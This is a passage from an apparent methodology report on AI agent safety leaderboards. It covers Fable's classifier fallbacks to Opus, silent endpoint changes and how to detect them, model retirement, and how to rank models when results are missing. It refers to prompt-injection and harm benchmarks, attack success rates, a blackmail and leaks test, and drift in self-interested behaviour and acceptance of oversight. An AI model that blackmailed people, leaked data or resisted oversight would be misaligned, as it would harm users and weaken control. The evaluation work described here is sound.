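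| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | at least 37.6% | calculated from Vals AI's scores |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| ProgramBench | 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

The GPQA figure is a minimum. Vals AI gave Fable a score of 93.18% with Opus's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The difference of 37.62 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus got right. It leaves out any that Fable refused and Opus got wrong, and there were probably some.

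Rates per session, task and request aren't interchangeable. If each request in an agent's run had an independent 2% chance of triggering the fallback, a run of 30 requests would have a 45% chance (1 − 0.98^30) of including at least one answer from Opus.

The testers dealt with the refusals in different ways:

- Artificial Analysis published only the blended result. Fable came first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9.
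- Vals AI published scores with and without Opus's help. Its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond Fable fell from second place to 94th.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of those it handled alone, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It passed 17.6% of the tasks that switched to Opus, and 22.0% overall.
- ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, at first withheld its verified evaluation because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

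The Agents' Last Exam numbers are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had switched to Opus, the overall rate would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and switched tasks differently. They had to find the switches in separate log entries because Claude Code, the Anthropic app they used as a scaffold, didn't record them in the answers.

ARC Prize objected to Anthropic keeping test data, not to blocked answers. It requires every provider it tests to keep none of the data, because a private test loses its value if the questions leak. Anthropic said it needed the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms, and that it wouldn't train models on them. Both positions are reasonable, but the disagreement left a gap in the table for reasons unrelated to Fable's ability.

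Fable also launched with a safeguard, invisible to testers, on requests about developing frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, while invisible ones had let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. From then on, flagged requests visibly went to Opus. A tester who ran AI research tasks in the first days would have had no reliable way to identify the affected answers.

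### Testing later versions of Fable

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch and later restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that the restored model scored 54.8% on a software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below its June result. Nearly all of the drop was in debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model's score on professional services tasks barely changed.

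Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests.

Refusals were still common on some tests of Fable 5.1, released in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Opus models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, which tests the ability to keep software services running. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks) if those 195 tasks counted as failures. Fable therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. All three scores are correct, but the 42% applies only to tasks that the classifiers let through, which may well have been easier or harder than the rest.

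Some runs stop after the agent has done part of the work. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on several of its benchmarks most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the analysis had begun. The agent had typically run four commands by then. A run like this on a safety test could include harmful actions before the block, so the grader needs to check the completed steps instead of marking the whole run as safe.

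ARC Prize's *Results* now includes all three versions of Fable. Fable 5 and 5.1 have scores on two of the three benchmarks, and Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three. The list has no explanation for the earlier blanks. Data retention may not be the cause, since several other models also have blanks.

Testers can therefore measure more of Fable than they could in June, but not all of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 still has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that set it apart from Mythos.

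### Whether a blocked request should count

If a ranking compares deployed systems, a blocked harmful request should count as safe, because the user didn't get the harmful result. An answer from a fallback model should also count, whether it is safe or harmful. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. Those attacks belong in Fable's score as a product, since a customer who asks for Fable is exposed to them, but they don't measure how well Fable itself resists attacks.

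Such a ranking should also show how often the system blocks harmless tasks. Otherwise a provider could reach the top by blocking everything. The evaluator should reword some of the harmful requests, since a filter may block a benchmark's published requests but miss the same requests in other words.

Evaluators also need to describe precisely which system they tested. UK AISI notes that Anthropic's automatic fallback works only through Anthropic's own API, and that Inspect ignores the setting, with a warning, when the tester uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Two evaluators with the same settings could therefore test different systems, one that passes a flagged request to Opus and one that refuses it.

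If the ranking compares models alone, a request blocked by a separate filter should be treated as a missing result that counts neither for nor against the model. Such results are not missing at random. Suppose a filter stops 40 of 100 harmful tasks, and the agent's average harm score on the other 60 is 0.30. The agent and filter together get a safety score of 1 − (60 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.82. The model's own score could be anywhere from 0.42, if it had fully completed all 40 blocked tasks, to 0.82, if it had done no harm on any of them. A rival with no filter and a score of 0.75 is the less safe system, but either model could be the safer one.

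The evaluator could instead compare all the models on the 60 tasks that got through. This would put them on equal terms but drop the tasks the provider considered most dangerous, so the results would support a claim only about milder requests.

A refusal that the model itself writes is part of its behavior and counts under either approach, so the logs must distinguish it from a block by a filter. Inspect records a block by Claude's classifiers with its own stop reason and, usually, the policy area that triggered it. But when a fallback model answers, Anthropic's API doesn't report why the classifier declined the original request. An evaluator who wants both the product's score and the reasons for its blocks needs to run the test once with the fallback on and once with it off.

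## Keeping results current when models change or are retired

A result that was correct on the day of the test can be wrong a few months later. The provider may change what runs behind the endpoint, or shut the endpoint down, while the number in the table stays the same.

### What can change behind a name

A silent update is a change that the provider doesn't announce. Kapoor and colleagues ran into one while building HAL. On the day DeepSeek released R1-0528, a new version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI started serving the new version from its existing R1 endpoint under the old name. Runs from before and after that day therefore appear to test the same model when they tested different versions.

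They also found that numerical precision could vary from call to call. A host can store a model's weights in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. By default, the aggregator OpenRouter could send one request to a host that used 4-bit numbers and the next to one that used 8-bit numbers. An agent makes many requests per task, so one run could mix the two.

Providers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Providers can also change safety filters without changing the underlying model, as happened with Fable 5.

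Some model changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs at Anthropic in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that changed without a new version, citing a fall in the share of its code that ran without edits from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. But the study that measured this fall compared two versions that OpenAI had labeled as different, so it's a poor example of a silent update.

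*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded how a chatbot responded over 20 turns. It tested the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behavior reversed. A reversal is a much bigger problem for a ranking than a small drift. The study is small, with 56 conversations in its main tests, and it covers chat, not agents.

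OpenAI designed that endpoint to match the ChatGPT app, so it was likely to change. A name with a date in it, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is a safer choice because the provider at least implies that the model will stay fixed. But systems with the same model name can still behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app.

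An evaluator should therefore record the full model name, host, settings and date of every run, and the precision if known. Anyone who uses an aggregator should use the same host for every run.

### Four ways to detect a change

One way to check whether a model has changed is to run the same benchmark repeatedly and compare the scores. Chauvin and colleagues used 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra, compared earlier and later accuracy on each question, and averaged the differences. Running this test every hour for a year would cost $332 per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. The test can miss changes that don't affect algebra. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a broader benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

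Another approach is to compare samples of the model's answers. Model Equality Testing, which Chauvin and colleagues used as a baseline, collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts and checks whether old and new answers differ from each other more than answers within each group do. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a permutation test pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the random groups differ by as much as the real ones. The method costs $146 a year to run.

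Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use a similar method with 800 short requests per check. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate a distance for each prompt:

D = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

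If nothing has changed, D should be close to zero. The system adds up D over all prompts and accumulates evidence from one check to the next. In controlled tests, it took only one check to detect a new model family, a new version, new serving software or lower precision. It took 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

Tracking token probabilities is far cheaper. Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method of Chauvin and colleagues works like this:

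1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back, with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat this to collect a set of samples, because the values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed.
3. Average the log probability of each token in the old samples and in the new ones.
4. Take the absolute difference for each token and average those differences.
5. Use a permutation test to check whether the result is larger than normal fluctuation.

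Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 last month and have −0.7, −1.1 and −3.6 now. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.3. Hourly monitoring costs 14 cents a year because each request uses only a few tokens. But only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this problem by using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. At temperature zero, a model should always produce its most likely token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. When two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny fluctuations determine which one the model produces. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

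To find such prompts, the method sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples the chosen prompts 50 times for reference, then checks five of them with three requests each. One prompt isn't enough because, even if the tie were intact, all three requests would return the same token a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

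The table compares the four methods. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Hourly checks for a year | Detection score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark | $332 | 0.88 | Changes outside the benchmark's subject |
| Comparison of output samples | $146 | 0.67 | Small changes |
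| Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 | Any change on an endpoint that hides them |
| Nearly tied tokens | $2.20 | 0.90 | Changes where no tied prompt exists or the first token is hidden |

The scores come from small open models that the researchers altered, for example by fine-tuning them or deleting some of their weights. The last row covers a larger set of models than the other three, so 0.90 and 0.92 aren't strictly comparable. The tied-token method found usable prompts on 78% of 131 cheap commercial endpoints. It failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which is where the first token appears.

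The cheap methods have a bigger gap for safety rankings. Both would miss a new filter that blocks requests about malware, because it wouldn't change the answer to "x". An evaluator should add a few requests that the provider's filters are likely to block, and record how often they get through. A fault that affects only some requests is also easy to miss. At the peak of Anthropic's routing errors, a check of 15 requests would have included about two affected ones, probably too few to stand out.

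A provider could also recognize the test prompts and keep its answers to them constant. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, since it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would look worse than an undisclosed update. In any case, varying the prompts takes little effort.

### How often endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They monitored some endpoints for only part of that period, so the total was 42.8 endpoint-years, equivalent to monitoring 42.8 endpoints for one year.

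| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Crusoe, Hyperbolic, DeepSeek | 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 13 |
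| Total | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company that hosts such a model can change its version, precision or software, even though people often assume that these models are the most stable. The host matters for closed models too. The study found a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, but none in a dated version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's service over roughly the same months.

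No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 also appear to be duplicates, because the same change appeared on a free and a paid endpoint for the same model. However, the study counted a change only if the average difference in log probability exceeded 1.0, so the shift of 0.3 in the example above wouldn't have counted.

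The results are limited evidence about closed models in general, because the study could include only endpoints that return token probabilities, and its ten providers don't include Anthropic or Google. It found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring OpenAI, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

If changes happen at random at the study's average rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, the chance that an endpoint changes at least once within t years is 1 − e^(−0.86t). Over six months that is 35%, so about seven endpoints in a 20-model table would change. The chance that at least one of the 20 changes is 1 − e^(−0.86 × 20 × 0.5), or 99.98%.

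A table of 20 closed models would probably have fewer changes. The three changes found in closed models came from xAI and Azure. Together with OpenAI, those providers account for 11.3 endpoint-years, which gives a rate of about 0.27 changes per endpoint per year and a 93% chance of at least one change in the table within six months. Because this estimate is based on only three changes, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

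The tied-token method gave a higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026 and found lasting changes on eight of them, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. These were mostly cheap endpoints, which may change more often than others. One of the eight changes matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog saying that the company redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. Together AI announced this change, but an evaluator who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it.

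Hosts of the same model also differ a lot in stability. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies serving Kimi K2. The endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. For an open-weight model, the developer's own endpoint may therefore be a better choice than the cheapest host. Running a downloaded copy is better still if the evaluator has the hardware.

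### Measuring the effect on safety

An alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the agent became more or less safe, since the cause could be a new graphics card. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Measuring the effect takes far more data than detecting the change. Suppose attacks succeeded 10% of the time against the old version, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has risen to 15%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent trials needed for each version is:

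n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Testing each version would cost about $1,250 at HAL's average of $1.84 per run, compared with 14 cents for a year of monitoring. Wang and colleagues ran 44 AgentHarm tasks per model. With that many tasks, the evaluator could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the rate reached about 34%.

Running those 44 tasks 16 times each would give 704 runs, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent trials. They would give a good estimate of how the model changed on those tasks but a poor estimate of how it changed on others. Many of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases share a user request or an attacker instruction, so they amount to fewer than 1,054 independent trials.

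Comparing the two versions task by task can reduce the number of tasks needed. If 7% of tasks go from safe to unsafe and 2% go the other way, about 280 tasks are enough to detect the same five-point rise. This works only if the evaluator saved the old result for every task, not just the final score.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a careful way to compare two versions of a model. The method starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much difference noise alone produces. Both versions then answer the same questions. Each question comes in six wordings, which the analysis treats as one unit because their answers are related. If the method finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed.

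Kaplan tested the method on two small open models after fine-tuning them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior didn't change, but the scores for self-interested behavior and acceptance of human oversight did. An evaluator who retests a model should therefore compare scores for each type of risk separately. Chishti and colleagues recommend that companies building products on these models do the same and set a minimum standard for each type.

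The reasoning setting also affected the results. One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. Training it on data that was three-quarters harmful made no visible difference to its answers with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately and tested chat answers, so they may not resemble what a provider's update does to an agent. Still, a retest should use the original reasoning setting and ideally add a run with reasoning off.

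### When providers retire models

Providers eventually close old models, usually with some notice:

| Provider | Notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models; dates can differ on cloud platforms |
| Google | Case by case in the examples below |

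OpenAI allows itself to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It also announced on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half of what it promises for generally available models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out the 60-day notice rule, and requests to a model fail after its retirement date.

Google planned to shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on March 31, 2026, but later moved the date to June 1, according to *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a thread on its developer forum. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Google says these models aren't deprecated, but new evaluators can't rerun existing Gemini 2.5 results. Evaluators who expect to check a model later should start using it early.

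Providers can also switch a deployment to a newer model before they retire the old one. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracking page, reports that Microsoft planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on March 9, 2026, three weeks before their retirement. A test of GPT-4o in those weeks could have reached a newer model.

These dates make even recent tables hard to reproduce. HAL tested nine models in 2025:

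| Model | Status at its developer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closure set for June 1, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 | retired |
| o4-mini | closed October 23, 2026 |
| o3, GPT-5 | closing December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | closing January 14, 2027 |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | weights available to download |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the o4-mini date, and *Anthropic models*, an independent list, gives the status of the two Claude models. By mid-January, outsiders will probably be able to rerun only the two DeepSeek models without special arrangements. HAL has no result for Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web. Cost was once the only obstacle to getting one, but the test may now be impossible to run.

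One endpoint's behavior reversed between Kirgis and colleagues' two tests. It closed on July 23, 2026, so nobody can test it a third time. In Wang and colleagues' results, o3-mini did well on both InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but access to it closed in October.

OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after it is retired. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models limits research, and says the company has committed to preserving their weights. This makes later access possible, but it only helps outside evaluators if the company lets them run the model.

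Replacing a retired model's result with its successor's is a mistake, because attack success can rise or fall between generations. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families and found that attack success rose by 8% between GPT generations and by 10% between Claude generations, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Within the GPT family, attacks that used images became more successful, while text-only attacks became slightly less so. The recommended successor can also change. OpenAI suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 in August 2026, but by November it suggested GPT-6.1 Sol.

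### Freezing, labeling, removing and retesting

Someone who maintains a ranking has four options for old results.

Freezing the whole table at a set date keeps the comparison fair, because every model faced the same test at about the same time. This suits a research paper, but the table becomes less useful to buyers each month as the models on sale change.

Labeling keeps old rows next to new ones and marks them with the test date, the exact version and whether the model is still available. A similar note can identify newer models that may have had an advantage. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of harmful chatbot behavior, names four models released in September 2026, after its opening prompts and the results of the other 22 models became public in May. Readers can then allow for the possibility that the four newer models benefited from the published material.

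A list for buyers can reasonably leave out retired models, since buyers can't use them, but the underlying data should keep their results. A retired model may be the only one tested on two particular benchmarks or with two particular scaffolds, and deleting its results can leave no valid way to compare other models. Deleting old results also hides whether a developer's models have become safer over time.

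Retesting is the best option for models that are still available, as long as the decision to retest doesn't depend on the score. Suppose a model's true safety score is 80 and each test has a standard error of 4 points. If the developer asks for one retest when the first result is below 80, and the new result replaces the old one, the published score will average 81.6 because only low results are replaced.

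A fairer rule is to retest every available model on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, and to retest a model sooner if monitoring or an announcement suggests it has changed. The new result should replace the old one in the main table whether it's better or worse, and the evaluator should keep the old one as a dated record. If money is short, the evaluator can choose at random which unchanged models to retest.

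Retirement needs its own rule, because 60 days may not be long enough to get funding and fix a broken scaffold. OpenAI's API lists the shutdown dates of its models, so a script can check for new dates. When one appears, the evaluator should fill the model's most important empty cells, repeat any doubtful runs and save the complete transcripts. A later grader can still score these after the shutdown, when nobody can produce new ones.

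### Which models gain from mixing old and new results

Differences between test dates can favor either side:

| What changed between the tests | Which model looks too safe |
|---|---|
| The test tasks became public | The newer model, if its training included them |
| The benchmark added stronger attacks | The older model, which never faced them |
| The evaluator repaired a scaffold | The older model, if its agent had often failed to act |
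| A provider weakened its safeguards after the test | The model with the outdated result |
| A provider strengthened its safeguards after the test | Its rivals, by comparison |

There's little evidence on which of these effects is largest, so it would be wrong to assume that old results always make old models look better than they are. Retired models do have a lasting advantage, because nobody can find new faults in them through the public API. A developer that quickly fixes the problems an evaluator reports is at a disadvantage, because the poor result stays in the table until someone retests the model.

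Evaluators can correct for some changes in the test between rounds by rerunning one model, called an anchor, in every round. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own hardware works best, since its weights and numerical precision stay fixed. If the anchor's score moves by more than chance would explain, the test has changed.

Suppose an older model scored 0.82 for safety in January, when the anchor scored 0.80, and a newer model scored 0.78 in July, when the anchor scored 0.75. The older model looks safer by 0.04, but it beat the anchor by only 0.02, while the newer model beat it by 0.03. Comparing models by their lead over the anchor assumes that the change in the test affected every model equally, which is doubtful when a repaired scaffold helps some agents much more than others. Using several anchors of different ability would show whether that assumption is reasonable. If their scores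 move by different amounts, the old and new results don't belong in one ranking.

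## Ranking models on the results that exist

Most tables still have blanks when the budget runs out, and the evaluator has to rank the models anyway. The choice of rule can decide which model comes first. Here is an invented table of safety scores, from 0 to 100, for three models on three equally important benchmarks:

| Model | Easy | Middling | Hard | Average of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
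| A | 95 | 80 | 50 | 75 |
| B | 93 | 78 | blank | 85.5 |
| C | 90 | blank | 60 | 75 |

### Averaging the filled cells

The simplest rule, averaging whatever results each model has, puts B first at 85.5, with A and C tied at 75. But B leads only because it has no result on the hard benchmark. A beats B on both benchmarks they share.

Averaging only the filled cells gives the same result as filling each blank with the model's own average. For B, that means assuming a score of 85.5 on a benchmark where A scored 50 and C scored 60. An evaluator who entered 85.5 would have to defend the number, but few readers will notice the same assumption when the cell is blank.

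BenchLM, a website that ranks AI models, has described a similar error in its own ranking. It placed Qwen3.7 Max below Qwen3.7 Plus, although Max had won on 27 of the 32 benchmarks they shared. Plus could have won some of the other five by large margins, but 27 wins are hard to outweigh. Readers expect a model called Max to beat one called Plus from the same company, so this reversal is easy to notice. The same error between two different companies' models would be much harder to spot.

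Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, used simulations to measure how much averaging only the available results distorts a ranking. The simulated systems had known abilities, so Kang could compare each ranking with the true order. With no results missing, averaging recovered the order perfectly. Another simulation had eight security products and six kinds of attack, with a third of the results missing and one weak product tested only on the easiest attacks. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81 in that simulation.

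Kang then varied the share of missing results and the spread of difficulty over 150 combinations. When models tended to miss tests of a particular difficulty, the correlation fell as low as 0.24, with 70% of results missing and the widest spread. When results were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. How safe an average is to use therefore depends on both the fill rate and whether some models skipped the hard tests.

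The simulated data came from the same formula that underlies the statistical method Kang recommends instead of averaging, so the study is weak evidence for that method. It is stronger evidence against averaging, because the problem with averaging is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the formula.

Averaging can also make a model look less safe than it is. In the table by Li and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm result. Ten of the other eleven models did well on that benchmark, with harm scores of 0.20 or less. Converting all the results to safety scores and averaging those available for each model puts Maverick last at 0.50, just behind Grok 4.20 at 0.54. Maverick's average includes AgentDojo, on which most models did very poorly, but not AgentHarm.

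Kang suggests that averaging is adequate when more than 95% of the table is full and the tests differ little in difficulty. Li and colleagues' table meets the first condition, with 47 of 48 cells filled, but not the second, because the average safety score was 0.96 on InjecAgent and 0.21 on AgentDojo.

### Keeping only shared benchmarks

An evaluator can instead rank the models on their common support, the benchmarks for which all of them have results. In the example, that is only the easy benchmark, and the order is A, B, C. This method compares every model on the same test, but it discards four of the seven results, including C's 60, the best score on the hard benchmark.

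Dropping a model can bring a benchmark back:

| Models kept | Benchmarks they share | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | easy | A 95, B 93, C 90 |
| A, B | easy, middling | A 87.5, B 85.5 |
| A, C | easy, hard | C 75, A 72.5 |
| B, C | easy | B 93, C 90 |
| A | all three | A 75 |

Each of the three models comes first in at least one row, so an evaluator who decides which models to drop after seeing the scores can pick the winner. Evaluators should set the roster and decide which models to drop before seeing the scores.

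Dropping models with missing results can also change the estimated correlation between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues estimated a correlation of +0.28 between scores on InjecAgent and scores on their blackmail and leaks test, after adjusting for general knowledge, using the 21 models with the necessary results. The correlation rose to +0.47 when they used only the 18 models that also had results on R-Judge and AgentHarm.

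The correlation increased only because requiring complete results excluded Command-R, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B. Command-R was an extreme case, with the lowest InjecAgent score of all the models. Both correlations, with and without these three models, are too uncertain to rely on.

To measure overall agreement among their four benchmarks, Li and colleagues needed models with results on all four, so they left out Maverick and used the other eleven. When they compared two benchmarks at a time, they kept Maverick wherever it had both results. This seems sensible because it excludes Maverick only where the calculation requires it.

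Li and colleagues measured overall agreement between the rankings at 0.10, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Such low agreement is a problem for any rule that combines the columns, because if four benchmarks rank models in unrelated orders, their average mostly reflects how much weight each one gets, even in a complete table. Li and colleagues declined to merge their results into one leaderboard. The averages calculated from their table here show how blanks affect a ranking and shouldn't be used to judge the models.

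### Comparing two models at a time

Another rule compares each pair of models on everything the two share. It drops no model, and in the example it uses all seven results:

- A beats B by 2 points on both the easy and the middling benchmark.
- B beats C by 3 points on the easy benchmark.
- C beats A by an average of 2.5 points on the easy and hard benchmarks.

These results form a circle, so they can't produce a ranked list. Counting wins doesn't help, because each model has one.

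The missing results cause this circle. In a full table, every model has an average over the same benchmarks, and averages can always be put in order. If the rule counts wins instead of averaging scores, circles can appear in complete data too. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tested this on results from MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. It compared each pair of models on three measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the model that did better on most of them won. It found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search tried many sets of three measures and counted a subject if any set produced a circle, so the result shows that circles are easy to find but doesn't show that most rankings contain one.

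The circle in the example is useful because it shows that the order depends on which benchmarks each pair of models shares. Anyone who turns the three comparisons into a ranked list has to ignore at least one of them.

### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can keep all the results and calculate how much the missing scores could change each model's average. B's missing score must be between 0 and 100, so B's average over all three benchmarks is between (93 + 78 + 0) / 3 = 57 and (93 + 78 + 100) / 3 = 90.3. C's average is between 50 and 83.3. A has no missing scores, and its average is 75.

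All six orders of the three models fit these ranges. If B scores 50 on the hard benchmark and C scores 50 on the middling one, the order is A, B, C. If B scores 60 and C scores 95, it is C, B, A.

The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he shows that missing results have the same effect as unusable answers, making the range as wide as the missing share. B's range is therefore 33.3 points wide, and adding tasks to the benchmarks B completed wouldn't narrow it.

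An old objection is that such ranges are too wide to use. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later wrote that its error figures were too large to be useful. His objection is reasonable for tables with more missing results. The 45 incomplete configurations in the larger HAL table would have ranges averaging about 75 points, which would provide almost no information.

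The ranges can be quite informative for tables with few blanks. Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm result, but whatever it would have scored, its average safety score over Li and colleagues' four benchmarks must lie between 0.375 and 0.625. Nine of the other eleven models have averages above 0.625, so Maverick ranks tenth, eleventh or twelfth. Accounting for noise in the existing results would widen the range somewhat.

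*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a general rule for turning such score ranges into ranges of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest possible score is above its highest possible score. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number whose highest possible score is below its lowest possible score. In the three-model example, each model could rank anywhere from first to third.

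Ranking models by the midpoints of their ranges (75 for A, 73.7 for B and 66.7 for C) amounts to filling every blank with 50, an assumption with no more support than B's 85.5. In 1,000 simulations by Ameur and colleagues, midpoint rankings gave every model its correct rank, or a tie consistent with it, in only 3.7% of runs, while the ranges of ranks always included the true ranks. The simulations moved the midpoints away from the true scores in alternating directions, which makes midpoint rankings especially inaccurate, so the method would probably do better elsewhere.

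Assumptions can narrow the ranges, but the stronger they are, the less credible the conclusion, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Most people would accept the assumption that no model does better on the hard benchmark than on the middling one. B's missing score is then at most 78 and its average at most 83, so B could still be ahead of or behind A. If we instead assume that B does no better than A on the hard benchmark, because it did worse on the other two, B's average is at most 73.7 and A is ahead. But that ranking depends entirely on a guess about the missing result.

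### Break-even scores

A break-even score is the missing score at which two models would tie. A's three scores add up to 225 and B's two add up to 171, so B passes A only if it scores above 54 (225 − 171) on the hard benchmark. That threshold is 4 points above A's score of 50 because B trails A by 2 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

C overtakes A only if it scores above 75 on the middling benchmark. When both models in a pair are missing a score, their order depends on both missing scores. For example, C overtakes B only if its score on the middling benchmark is more than 21 points above B's score on the hard one.

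Readers can then judge whether these scores are likely. B has scored slightly worse than A on everything so far, so it would have to break that pattern to beat A by more than 4 points. But C trailed A by 5 points on the easy benchmark and beat it by 10 on the hard one, so the gap between two models can reverse from one benchmark to another. A is probably safer than B, but the evidence is too weak to publish that order as settled. C's 75 is close to what the other two models scored on the medium-difficulty benchmark, so the order of A and C is very uncertain.

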